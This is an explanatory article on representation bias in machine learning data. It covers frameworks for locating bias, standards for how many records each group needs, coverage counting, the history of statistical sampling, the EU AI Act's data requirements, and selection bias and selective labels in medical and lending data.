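# Representation bias in training and test data: how missing and thinly sampled groups make models unfair

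## What representation bias is and how it differs from other faults in data

Representation bias occurs when the data used to build a machine learning model contain too little of some part of the population the model will serve, and the model works worse for those people as a result. Machine learning software finds patterns in past examples and applies them to new cases. Banks, employers and hospitals use it to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a medical test. A model can do well on average and still be unfair if it makes more errors about one group than about another. A shortage of examples can cause this gap, and adding examples is then a sensible remedy. Other faults in data can cause much the same gap, but adding examples does not fix them.

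Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, explain the difference with two invented colleagues. A medical researcher trains a model on hospital records to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses them more often in women than in men. She suspects that the records include too few women with heart attacks, so she gathers more and retrains the model, and its performance for women improves. Her co-worker, who is hiring laboratory technicians, builds a model to predict from a résumé how suitable a candidate is. He trains it on ratings that people gave to candidates, and it rates women suitable much less often than men. He adds many more women to the data, but the model's behaviour does not change, because the ratings were a biased measure of how qualified the women were and more ratings from the same source had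 the same bias.

### How a population becomes a model

A dataset's target population is the people or things it is meant to represent. The builders of a loan-approval model might choose everyone who lives in the state where a bank will use it, everyone who has applied for a loan before, or everyone with a credit card. Each choice leaves out different people. The builders can rarely collect data on the whole target population, so they use a part of it, called the development sample. For each person in the sample, they need features, such as income, occupation and debt history, and a label, which is what the model must learn to predict. The label might be whether the person repaid an earlier loan. Builders often use an existing dataset instead of collecting their own.

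The builders then split the development sample. In Suresh and Guttag's example of 1,000 records, 600 are training data, from which the model learns, and the builders use another 100 to choose between versions of the model. The remaining 300 are test data, which the builders hold back until the end to check the model on cases that played no part in making it. Training usually means adjusting the model until its average error on the training data is as small as possible. The people the bank eventually applies the model to are the use population, and they may not resemble the development sample.

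A false negative is a positive case that the model misses, such as an undetected heart attack or a loan refused to someone who would have repaid it. A false positive is a negative case that the model classes as positive, such as a loan approved for someone who then defaults. Applicants worry more about wrongful refusals, and lenders about defaults. Comparing groups requires a separate error rate for each. Suppose that 100 women and 100 men in a test set had heart attacks, and that the model missed 30 of the women and 10 of the men. The false negative rate is 30 per cent for women and 10 per cent for men. The combined rate is 20 per cent, which understates the rate for women and overstates it for men.

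### The definition and three ways to meet it

Suresh and Guttag's definition of representation bias has two conditions. The development sample must contain too little of some part of the population, and the model must then perform poorly on new cases from part of the population it is used on.

The condition about performance matters because a gap in the data does not always do damage. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2021), a survey of ways to find and repair such gaps, describes an experiment in which models had to tell whether a point in a picture lay on a cat or on the background. The experimenters removed the training points from a patch around one ear and trained several kinds of model on the rest. Over the whole picture the models missed fewer than 5 per cent of the points on the cat, but inside the patch they missed as many as 54 per cent, because they had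 drawn the cat's outline straight across the place where the ear should be. When the experimenters instead emptied a patch well away from the outline, performance inside it differed from performance overall by only about 4 per cent. This task is much simpler than diagnosing a disease, but it shows that a low count is a warning and does not by itself establish harm, because the effect depends on whether the model can fill the gap correctly from the data around it.

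A sample can fall short in several ways. The builders may have chosen the wrong target population. A representative sample of Boston may represent Indianapolis badly, and one taken thirty years ago will probably not reflect Boston today. Even the right target population may contain small groups. For example, pregnant people may make up only 5 per cent of the adults aged 18 to 40 covered by a medical dataset, so even a perfect sample will give the model little data about pregnancy.

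The last way representation bias can arise is through limited or uneven sampling, which statisticians call sampling bias. For example, a model of an infectious disease may be meant for all adults, while medical data exist only for people who seemed ill enough to need further screening. Suresh and Guttag give the real example of ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures widely used to train image classifiers. About 45 per cent of the pictures come from the United States, 1 per cent from China and 2.1 per cent from India. They cite Shankar and colleagues, who found that a classifier trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on some categories, including "bridegroom", when the pictures came from countries such as Pakistan or India.

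"Better sampling" can therefore mean different things. A team in Boston could sample the city perfectly without helping anyone in Indianapolis, and a team that samples adults at random will keep finding that only about one in twenty is pregnant. Both teams need more records of the people their model serves badly. To get them, the Boston team may have to change its target population, and the other team may have to deliberately oversample pregnant people.

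### Where the fault enters

Suresh and Guttag also represent model building as a chain of functions, which helps to locate each fault. *X* and *Y* are the real qualities the builders care about, such as a person's financial circumstances and creditworthiness. Nobody can observe creditworthiness directly, so the builders record a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a credit score. *X′* and *Y′* are the recorded versions of *X* and *Y*. The target population has *N* members and the development sample has *n*.

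| Step | Function | What happens | Fault that can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | *s*: *X_N* → *X_n* | The builders obtain *n* cases out of *N* | Representation bias |
| Measurement | *r*: *X* → *X′* and *t*: *Y* → *Y′* | They record proxies for features and labels | Measurement bias |
| Learning | *f*: *X′* → *Y′* | Training fits a rule that leads from features to labels | Aggregation bias, learning bias |
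| Evaluation | *k* | The builders compute error rates on test data | Evaluation bias |
| Decision | *h* | A person or institution acts on the prediction | Deployment bias |

Representation bias enters through *s*, or earlier, through the choice of the target population that *s* draws on. Historical bias arises earlier still, in *X* and *Y* themselves. Among the faults lower in the table, learning bias comes from modelling choices that widen gaps between groups, evaluation bias comes from test data that do not match the use population, and deployment bias comes from using a model for something other than its purpose.

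In these terms, the medical researcher changed *s*, which was where the problem lay. Her co-worker also changed *s*, but the problem in his data was in *t*, the step that turned a candidate's real ability into a rating. Suresh and Guttag warn that choosing other features or labels may be misguided when the fault is in the sampling, and that anyone who repairs the sampling is assuming that the measurements are sound.

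The researcher's success depends on that assumption. Datasets often use a diagnosis as a proxy for having a condition, but doctors miss some conditions more often in some groups. If the hospital's doctors had missed many heart attacks in women, the researcher's additional records would have labeled some of those patients as healthy, and the model would have learned to miss such heart attacks too.

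### Faults that better sampling does not cure

Historical bias arises even when sampling and measurement are perfect, because data that accurately record the world can still produce a harmful model. A standard example is word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that software learns from large bodies of text to represent the meanings of words. Garg and colleagues, whom Suresh and Guttag cite, found that embeddings from a particular decade's text reflect that decade's biases about women and ethnic minorities, with words for jobs such as "nurse" and "engineer" close to words for women or for men. A larger sample of the same decade's writing would contain the same associations, since the writers put them there. Developers can weaken these associations by over-sampling some texts and under-sampling others, but doing so deliberately makes the sample less representative of its source.

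Measurement bias occurs when a proxy reflects the real quality poorly, or reflects it differently for different groups. Some American courts use software such as COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant will offend again. Such tools rely on data that use arrests as a proxy for crimes. Because police patrol minority communities more heavily, the same amount of crime leads to a different number of arrests there than elsewhere. COMPAS was more likely to wrongly flag Black defendants than white defendants as high-risk. Adding more arrest records from the same streets would repeat the distortion in the data.

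Wrong labels can make a model less accurate for one group even when no records are missing. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis*, Jones and Glocker (2025) tested this on eleven combinations of a medical image dataset and a patient characteristic, such as chest X-rays and sex. In each, they relabelled a random 25 per cent of the sick patients in one group as healthy, then compared models trained on these labels with models trained on the original ones. Where software could easily tell from an image which group a patient belonged to, the models became less accurate for the mislabelled group, while accuracy for the other group mostly did not fall. Where the groups were hard to tell apart, the researchers found no significant loss of accuracy, which they attributed to the model learning from the correct labels of everyone else. Because relabelling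 did not change the number of images, counting each group's records would not have revealed the fault.

Aggregation bias arises when builders fit one rule to groups that need different ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a 2026 chapter, gives a medical example in which the relationship between HbA1c, a blood measure of average sugar levels, and the complications of diabetes differs between ancestries. A model that had to predict complications for everyone from HbA1c alone would learn a compromise, which might suit none of the groups even if each supplied the same number of patients. If one ancestry supplied more patients, the compromise would shift towards that group and away from the rest, so representation bias and aggregation bias often make each other worse. Fixing aggregation bias requires a model that can apply different rules to different patients, and enough data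 to learn each rule.

### Two similar names

"Representational harm" is harm caused by how a system portrays people. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) lists stereotyping a group, demeaning it, erasing it and denying people the chance to identify themselves. Representational harm is an effect on people, whereas representation bias is a fault in data, and either can occur without the other. The heart-attack model can miss a woman's heart attack without demeaning or stereotyping women. A chatbot trained on vast amounts of text about a group may still repeat stereotypes about it. The two ideas are closest in erasure, the failure to acknowledge a group or what distinguishes it. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) quotes an observation by Corvi and colleagues that erasure is hard to identify because it often involves a lack of representation. The wording of some studies adds to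 the confusion. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026), a study of a very large image dataset, uses "representational bias" for unequal group shares and "stereotypical bias" for attributes that the data tie to particular groups.

In "representation learning", a representation is the set of numbers by which a model encodes an input internally, not a measure of who is in the data. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, trained a small network to compute one simple property of its input and one complicated property. It learned both perfectly, yet the simple property accounted for over half of the variation in its internal numbers and the complicated one for only about 5 per cent. The title refers to this imbalance. "Fair representation learning" does concern groups of people, but it means removing information about group membership from a model's internal encoding, not adding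 people to the sample.

### Where authors draw the line

The distinction between bad examples and missing ones is older than the current terms. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, examined data mining under American employment discrimination law and argued that an algorithm is only as good as its data. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), prepared for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, had drawn the distinction a year earlier. An employer's past assessments may be prejudiced, and a computer that learns from them will repeat the prejudice. Separately, the employer's records may contain too few members of a protected group. Suppose only a few older employees excel at a job, and their credentials differ from those of the many younger employees who also do well. Software will then probably learn to value the younger workers' credentials and overlook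 the older workers'.

One reason they give for such under-counting is that the employer had earlier refused to hire people from the group. Discrimination can thus leave a dataset with too few examples of a group, as well as with bad examples. Later authors disagree about whether to count such historical bias as a cause of representation bias. Shahbazi and colleagues do, along with skew in the underlying population and biased selection, though they say there is no consensus on the causes. Their example is an image search for American chief executives that returned mostly men, at a time when women led 8.1 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. Suresh and Guttag treat historical bias as separate from representation bias. On their account, a dataset with that share of women would describe the world correctly, and any harm would come from the world it describes.

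Much of this disagreement arises because the two classifications serve different purposes. The survey's explains why a group has few records, and past exclusion is often a good explanation. Suresh and Guttag's is designed to identify the step that needs changing, so it is the better guide to a remedy. If an employer hired few women but assessed them accurately, more records of women should help. If its managers also underrated the women they hired, collecting more assessments from the same managers will not fix the problem.

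Other definitions are narrower or wider. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, attribute representation bias to non-random sampling of subgroups. Under that definition, a random sample of adults has no representation bias, even if a model trained on it performs badly for the few pregnant people it includes. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, apply the term whenever social groups are unequally represented in data, whether over or under. Unequal representation is easy to measure, but this definition takes equal shares as the standard and leaves out the model's performance. That omission matters because when they balanced the groups in a body of text, filtered out stereotypes and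 trained several language models further on the result, the models did not consistently do better on tests of bias.

The data alone may not show which fault is present. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) compares two medical datasets in which a disease is more common in one group than in another. In a set of brain scans, older patients have more Alzheimer's disease because age raises the risk. In a set of skin images, the rate of disease differs by race because some patients had less access to the clinics that took the pictures. The statistical pattern can be the same in both, so telling them apart requires knowing how the patients came to be in each dataset. The difference matters because targeted collection could correct the skin images, while ignoring age would make a model of Alzheimer's disease worse.

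## What it means for data to be representative

Whether a dataset under-represents a group depends on the standard for how many records the group should have. Researchers use three standards, often without stating which one they mean. Under the proportional standard, a group's share of the data should match its share of the population. Under the equal standard, all groups should have similar numbers of records. Under the sufficient standard, each group should have enough records, whatever its share of the data. A dataset can meet any one of these standards and fail the other two.

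### Three standards applied to one sample

Suppose a dataset has *n* records, of which *n_g* belong to group *g*. The group's prevalence, *p_g*, is its share of the target population, and its allocation is its share of the data, *n_g*/*n*. The standards are then:

- Proportional: *n_g*/*n* = *p_g* for every group, at least approximately.
- Equal: *n_i*/*n_j* ≥ *τ* for every pair of groups *i* and *j*, where *τ* is a chosen threshold between 0 and 1. The lowest of these ratios is the representation rate. A rate of 1 means that all groups have the same number of records.
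- Sufficient: *n_g* ≥ *k* for every group, where *k* is a chosen minimum. A group that reaches the minimum has coverage.

Anyone with the dataset can check the equal and sufficient standards by counting. The proportional standard also requires knowing the makeup of the population, for instance from a census.

Shahbazi and colleagues give the example of people of Asian descent, who make up about 7 per cent of the population of the United States. A random sample of 1,000 residents would contain about 70 of them, though chance could easily make it 60 or 80. That meets the proportional standard but falls short of a coverage threshold of 100. It is also far from equality, since 70 divided by the remaining 930 is about 0.08. With two groups, a representation rate of 0.8 would require at least 445 records from the smaller group, because 445 divided by 555 is just over 0.8. The table compares this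 sample with four others.

| Sample | Records of the smaller group | Proportional (7 per cent) | Equal (ratio of at least 0.8) | Sufficient (at least 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people at random | 70 | Yes | No (0.08) | No |
| 10,000 people at random | 700 | Yes | No (0.08) | Yes |
| 1,000 people, smaller group over-sampled | 100 | No | No (0.11) | Yes |
| 1,000 people, groups nearly balanced | 445 | No | Yes (0.80) | Yes |
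| 100 people, groups balanced | 50 | No | Yes (1.00) | No |

Sampling ten times as many people at random solves the shortage but does not change the ratio between the groups. Over-sampling the smaller group can produce 100 records from it without enlarging the dataset, but the data then no longer match the population. A sample can meet both the proportional and equal standards only when the groups are of similar size in the population, as women and men are. None of the three standards is a rule for minimising the model's total error.

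Shahbazi and colleagues consider the representation rate a stronger safeguard than coverage, and a harder one to achieve. It is stronger in a dataset of 1,000, since 445 records are far more than 100. But the rate does not depend on the dataset's size, so a dataset with 50 people from each group has a perfect rate but too few people from either group. They also connect the rate to a theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues that a model generally cannot satisfy certain definitions of fairness at the same time if base rates differ between groups. The base rate is the proportion of positive cases within a group, such as the proportion of women who have heart disease. Including as many women as men does not make their rates of heart disease equal, so a representation rate of 1 does not remove the conflict.

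### Counting combinations of attributes

A dataset may have enough women and enough Asian people but very few Asian women, so coverage checks have to count combinations of attributes as well as single ones. Asudeh and colleagues, whose method the survey by Shahbazi and colleagues describes, call each combination a pattern. A pattern fixes some attributes and leaves the others open. The pattern "Asian", with gender and marital status left open, matches all 70 Asian people in the random sample of 1,000. If half of them are women, "Asian woman" matches 35 people, and if half of those women are married, "married Asian woman" matches only 17 or 18. With a threshold of 30, the first two patterns have coverage but "married Asian woman" does not.

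The number of patterns grows very quickly as attributes are added. An attribute with *c* possible values multiplies the number of patterns by *c* + 1, because a pattern can also leave it unspecified. With four races, two genders and two marital statuses, there are 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 patterns. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049, and twenty produce about 3.5 billion. A shortage of records becomes a problem before a shortage of computing power. Ten yes-or-no attributes divide people into 1,024 groups, so putting 30 records in each would take at least 30,720 records, and far more if some groups are rare. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) note in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* that when Yang and colleagues devised a way to balance the demographics of ImageNet, they could balance only one attribute at a time, because combining attributes such as race and gender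 left too few pictures in some categories.

Software can skip much of the counting. Everyone who matches "married Asian woman" also matches "Asian woman", so if the broader pattern has too few records, every narrower version of it must too. The software therefore needs to report only the broadest patterns that lack coverage, which Asudeh and colleagues call maximal uncovered patterns. Searching from the broadest patterns down is slow when nearly all patterns have coverage, because the search can rarely stop early. Searching from the narrowest patterns up, by adding their counts, is slow when few of them have coverage. The researchers' Deep-Diver algorithm quickly finds one maximal uncovered pattern, then rules out every broader and narrower version of it. No algorithm can guarantee to list all maximal uncovered patterns in polynomial time, and a person still has to discard the combinations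 that make no sense.

Age and income take too many values to count this way. In lecture notes for a course on responsible data science, Pathak and Tandel (2025) instead treat a case as covered if at least *K* records lie within a distance *R* of it. The result depends on the choice of *K* and *R*. For example, a larger *R* makes the same data look better covered.

Shahbazi and colleagues say that the threshold should come from a statistical analysis of the particular application. They also cite rules of thumb of about 30 records, or 20 to 50 for each minority subgroup. The figure of 30 comes from the central limit theorem, which states that the average of independent measurements follows a bell-shaped curve more closely as their number grows. Textbooks often treat 30 measurements as enough for this. But even for averages, the number needed depends on how lopsided the measurements are, and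 learning how an outcome depends on many features at once is harder than estimating an average. If a disease affects 2 per cent of a group, a random sample of 30 members will more often than not include nobody who has it. The group would then count as covered, but the model would have no examples of the disease in that group.

### When a gap in the data does harm

In the experiment with the picture of a cat, a gap in the training data around the ear did much more damage than a gap away from the outline. The outline was the decision boundary, where the correct answer changes from one class to the other. Points near the boundary determine where a model draws it, while points far from it mostly duplicate information from their neighbours.

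For models that predict a number, Shahbazi and colleagues argue that a gap in the data matters less where the number changes little between similar cases. Suppose the right dose of a medicine hardly changes between the ages of 30 and 50 but rises steeply during childhood. A model with no records of 40-year-olds could estimate their dose well from people of 35 and 45, but a model with no records of six-year-olds would be much more likely to get their dose wrong.

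Builders often cannot tell which kind of gap they have. The experimenters knew that the cat had an ear because they had the whole picture, but the remaining training points did not show it. Checking a model's errors directly is more informative where test records exist. SliceFinder, a tool by Chung and colleagues, searches for large groups on which a model does significantly worse than on everyone else, regardless of how many training records those groups have. It cannot find a problem in a group that is also missing from the test data.

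### The statistical debate on representative sampling

Statisticians were arguing about what makes a sample representative long before machine learning. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the debate to 1895, when the Norwegian statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer proposed to the International Statistical Institute that a population could be studied through a part of it. Some members considered this dangerous, and one objected that "one cannot replace by calculation the real observation of facts". Kiaer used the proportional standard, saying that a sample could be an "approximate miniature" of the population. He compared the population to a large barrel and the sample to a small one. If samples from every part of both barrels matched, he thought it reasonable to study the small barrel and draw conclusions about the large one.

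Chasalow and Levy use the term "universal representativeness" for a sample that matches the population on every variable at once. They argue that this is impossible because nobody can check every variable, and the sample would also have to match every combination of variables. A miniature of everything would even have to contain a miniature of itself. A claim that data are proportional therefore makes sense only for a stated list of attributes. For example, a sample can match the population on age, sex and race and still contain too few people with disabilities.

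Kiaer tried two ways of choosing people. One followed a mechanical rule, such as picking people by the first letter of their surname, so that nobody's preferences affected the choice. The other used census figures to match the sample to the country's industries and geography. These methods developed into random and purposive sampling. Purposive sampling relies on correlation. For example, a researcher could estimate the average length of people's right arms by choosing people whose left arms are of average length. This works well for arms, but most variables are less closely correlated, and statisticians who tried the method had difficulties. Random sampling avoids preference only on average, so any single sample can be a bad one, and Frederick Stephan remarked in 1939 that long-run accuracy was little comfort to "the victim of a poor draw".

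In 1934 Jerzy Neyman doubted that anyone could define a generally representative sample, but thought it possible to define a representative method of sampling. In the theory that grew out of his work, researchers must know each person's chance of selection, but the chances need not be equal. To get enough records of a small group, they can deliberately sample more of its members than is proportional, then give each of them less weight when estimating figures for the whole population. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard mention a study of suicide attempts that used a survey of this kind. The survey over-sampled Black people, Hispanic people and adults aged 18 to 24, and the researchers weighted the results to represent American civilians.

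Much of the data used in machine learning cannot be representative in Neyman's sense. Shahbazi and colleagues point out that data scientists usually work with "found data", which someone else collected for another purpose. Nobody knows each person's chance of appearing in a set of pictures copied from the web, so nobody can calculate the weights needed to correct for unequal chances. Builders can still compare each group's share of the data with its share in a census, but even if the shares match, the people sampled from each group may not be typical of it.

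In four papers published in 1979 and 1980, William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller reviewed how writers used the term "representative sample" and found six uses. Some writers used it to praise their data without giving a reason. Others meant that no selective forces had shaped the sample, that it was a miniature of the population, that it consisted of typical or ideal cases, or that it covered the population's variety. Scientific writers sometimes used the term as a deliberately vague label, which they then made precise by describing the sampling method. Kruskal and Mosteller recommended this last use because it lets readers judge the method for themselves.

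### What machine-learning researchers mean by it

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard looked for these uses in 140 papers that introduced new datasets at two major conferences, NeurIPS and ICCV, in 2021. The most common substantive claim was that the data were varied, which appeared in 61 per cent of the NeurIPS papers and 84 per cent of the ICCV papers. Only 14 and 31 per cent, respectively, presented their data as a miniature, and about 9 and 6 per cent made unsupported claims. One paper described text taken from Wikipedia as "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information".

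The paper recommends replacing vague uses of "representative" with measurable concepts, chiefly "reflection", which is the proportional standard, and "coverage". "Coverage" means that the sample includes the population's variety, which may require only one record from each relevant part of the population. One of the paper's measures of coverage is entropy, −Σ *s_i* log *s_i*, where *s_i* is group *i*'s share of the sample. Using natural logarithms, the random sample of 1,000 scores 0.25, and a sample split equally between two groups scores 0.69, the highest possible for two groups. Adding records without changing the shares does not change the score. The measure is therefore closer to the equal standard than to a minimum count, and a high score does not show that any group has enough records.

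To compare the concepts, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard used census records of 195,665 working people in California. They trained a simple model on samples of 31,306 people to predict income from features such as age, education, hours worked and race. One kind of sample matched California's mix of age, sex and race. Another favoured unusual people by giving them a higher chance of selection the more they differed from the people most similar to them. On Californians outside the training data, the matched sample gave a lower average squared error, 0.792 against 0.832. They then tested the models on the other 49 states and Puerto Rico. The sample favouring unusual people gave better results in 41 of the 50 places, and its error was 4 per cent lower on average.

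It also reduced differences between White people, who made up 62.2 per cent of the Californian records, and Native Americans, who made up 0.9 per cent. A measure of the gap in predicted incomes fell from 0.240 to 0.164. This gap is weak evidence of unequal error, since even a perfect model would predict different incomes for groups whose incomes really differ. A more relevant measure, which compares people with the same actual income, fell from 0.0017 to 0.0010, a large relative change in a very small number. A third sampling method, designed to choose records unlike one another, produced the most even mix of races but reduced the gaps less, to 0.214 and 0.0015, so evening out the groups evidently does not fully explain the improvement.

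The experiment suggests that the best sample depends on the model's purpose. A proportional sample suits a model that will serve the population it was drawn from and whose builders judge it by average error. A more varied sample can be better if the model will be used in other places or if the builders care about small groups. Chasalow and Levy also don't choose one best meaning of "representative", and they warn that the meanings differ in their practical and moral consequences.

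### "Sufficiently representative" in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will soon require providers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include software for hiring and credit scoring, to meet a standard of this kind. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 10*, consolidated on 27 July 2026, requires training, validation and testing data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible in view of the system's purpose. The data must also have "appropriate statistical properties", including, where applicable, for the groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. To the extent that the purpose requires, the data must reflect the system's intended geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting.

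The article gives no ratio or minimum count, but its wording fits the sufficient standard best, because it ties sufficiency to the system's purpose and mentions groups of people. A medical dataset could have the right proportion of pregnant patients and still contain too few for a system meant to treat them. The article also allows providers to meet the requirement with a combination of datasets, so they could add one about a small group even though the combined shares would no longer match the population. Providers must identify data gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them.

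A proportional reading has some support. The Commission's summary, which is not legally binding, states that datasets must "reflect" the characteristics of the place where the system will operate, though this may mainly concern the choice of target population, as in the example of Boston and Indianapolis. The article does not require equal numbers from every group.

Technical standards could make the requirement more precise, but they are late. Davenport (2025), convenor of the European group writing them, described the drafts in June 2025 in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. In the draft standard on bias, the section on ways of measuring bias included a note that help was welcome. The delay was one reason for the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026 that amends the Act. It kept the words "sufficiently representative"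 but postponed the date from which Article 10 applies, originally 2 August 2026. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date generally fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

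Checking whether a dataset has enough people from an ethnic minority usually requires knowing who belongs to that minority. European data protection law puts ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation among the "special categories" of data and restricts their use. Article 10(5) of the original AI Act made an exception for correcting bias. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) analysed that exception as part of a clash between non-discrimination law and data protection law. The 2026 regulation moved the exception to a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may process such data only where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record why they needed them, and delete them once they have corrected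 the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

Article 4a extends the exception to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems, without obliging them to look for bias. It also lets providers begin this work before Article 10 applies. But for high-risk systems it refers only to the duties to examine and correct bias, not to the separate requirement that data be sufficiently representative. A provider who wants to count ethnic groups would therefore have to show that the count is strictly necessary to find or correct a bias. Davenport's group had not tried to standardise the earlier version of the exception, partly because its members did not know how to turn "strictly necessary" into a technical test.

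## How non-random selection distorts the data

The people who enter a dataset are seldom a random sample of their group. Statisticians study this with a selection indicator, *S*, which equals 1 for a person who enters the data and 0 otherwise. Let *G* be a person's group, *X* their features and *Y* the outcome the model predicts. The population has a distribution P(*X*, *Y*, *G*), but the model's builders see only P(*X*, *Y*, *G* | *S* = 1), the distribution among people who entered the data. Selection bias is the difference between the two distributions.

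For an outcome such as illness, Bayes' rule gives the difference exactly:

P(ill | *S* = 1) = P(ill) × P(*S* = 1 | ill) / P(*S* = 1)

If ill people are twice as likely as the average person to enter the data, illness is twice as common in the records as in the population. If everyone is equally likely to enter, the two rates differ only by chance.

### How people drop out of the data

A sampling frame is the list or source from which researchers draw a sample, and anyone outside it has no chance of selection. Shahbazi and colleagues give the example of a survey of teenagers' illegal drug use that includes only high-school students. It misses teenagers who have dropped out or who learn at home, and surveying more high schools would not reach them. Even a very large frame can leave people out. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) mentions American wage records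 that cover more than 90 per cent of the workforce but exclude all federal employers.

Self-selection occurs when people's own choices determine whether they appear in the data. Posts on a social network, for example, come only from people who joined it and chose to write. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, point out that loan applicants may have other options. An applicant with a better offer may take it, and the first lender never learns whether they would have repaid. If better offers go mostly to creditworthy people, the remaining borrowers are riskier than the applicants as a whole.

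A person may answer a whole survey but refuse to let the researchers link the answers to medical records. GESIS, a German social-science institute, lists this refusal of consent as a source of representation bias in linked data, separate from low survey response rates and errors in the linking itself.

Researchers also filter records they already have, often for good reasons. In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (2024), Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues compared Black and White patients in the emergency departments of two American hospitals. To make the comparison fair, they paired each Black patient's visit with a visit by a White patient of the same age, sex, main complaint and urgency, and dropped the visits that had no match. At the Boston hospital, this kept 51 per cent of Black patients' visits but only 19 per cent of White patients'. The matched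 visits suit the comparison, but they would be a poor sample of the hospital's White patients, whose median age was nine years higher than that of its Black patients. Researchers can restore records they have filtered out, unlike those missing from the sampling frame.

### Wrong shares and wrong pictures

Selection distorts the data least when a person's chance of being included depends only on their group. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 members each, and 100 members of each group are ill. A registry records half of A and a tenth of B, choosing at random within each group. It will contain about 500 people from A, of whom 50 are ill, and 100 from B, of whom 10 are ill. Group B's share has fallen from a half to a sixth, but the illness rate is still about 10 per cent in both groups. This is called a subpopulation shift, in which the groups' shares change but the distribution of the data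 within each group stays the same. Giving each record from B five times the weight of a record from A restores the original shares.

Selection distorts the data within a group when it depends on the outcome, or on unrecorded traits related to it. Suppose people enter the data when a doctor refers them for a test. Doctors refer 90 per cent of ill people in group A but only 50 per cent of those in group B, perhaps because they take B's symptoms less seriously. They refer 10 per cent of healthy people in both groups.

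| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ill members | 100 | 100 |
| Ill people in the records | 90 | 50 |
| Healthy people in the records | 90 | 90 |
| All records | 180 | 140 |
| Illness rate in the records | 50% | 36% |
| True illness rate | 10% | 10% |

The records greatly overstate how common illness is in both groups, and make it look much more common in A than in B. A model that learned these rates would put A's risk at 50 per cent and B's at 36 per cent. If a hospital then ordered further tests for anyone with a predicted risk above 40 per cent, it would test everyone in A and nobody in B, although illness is equally common in both.

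Reweighting by group cannot correct the illness rate recorded for B. To make the groups count equally, the builders would give every record from B the same weight, *w*. The 50 ill people and 90 healthy people would then count as 50*w* and 90*w*. This changes B's influence on the total, but its recorded illness rate is still 50*w*/(140*w*), or 36 per cent. Collecting ten times as many records through the same referrals would not help either, since it would multiply both counts by about ten.

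Including everyone and treating those without a test as healthy, which Chang and colleagues describe as a common practice in medical AI, does not solve the problem either. The illness rate would then be 90 in 1,000 for A and 50 in 1,000 for B. These rates are closer to the truth, but B still looks healthier than A, and 50 ill members of B are now labelled "healthy", which turns the selection problem into a measurement error.

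Real differences in testing are smaller than in this example, and the same group is not always tested more. At the Boston hospital, Chang and colleagues found that 69.6 per cent of White patients and 60.5 per cent of Black patients had a complete blood count. After matching, the difference shrank to 1.7 percentage points. White patients were also slightly more likely to have a blood culture, which looks for serious infection, but Black patients were more likely to have a troponin test, which looks for heart damage (19.3 against 17.2 per cent).

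A lower testing rate does not by itself mean that doctors missed more illness, because some tests are unnecessary. In *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions*, Ellenbogen, Weygandt and colleagues (2024) studied 3.68 million emergency visits that ended in discharge with a diagnosis such as chest pain or fainting. Black patients had lower odds than White patients of getting a test related to their diagnosis, and the researchers suggest that White patients may have had more tests than they needed. The distortion depends on how much more often doctors test ill people than healthy ones within each group, which overall testing rates do not show.

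### Selective labels

In the referral example, a decision determines whose outcomes are recorded. Outcomes recorded only after a certain earlier decision are called selective labels, and they are common wherever institutions use models to make decisions about people.

A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses unusual data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and approved 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally have rejected. In 66 per cent of these cases, the customer fell behind on payments for at least three months in a row, compared with 39 per cent of the 39,579 applications accepted in the usual way. The gap partly shows that the company's screening worked, but it also means that a model trained only on accepted applicants learns from a much safer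 group than the full set of applicants it has to score.

The problem can also reinforce itself, because each new model determines whose outcomes the company sees next. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, a 2026 paper, describes a toy case in which a model accepts only one type of applicant, all of whom turn out well. Retraining on their outcomes pushes the model's single parameter to its highest permitted value, because the data include nobody whose outcome could show that the rule is wrong.

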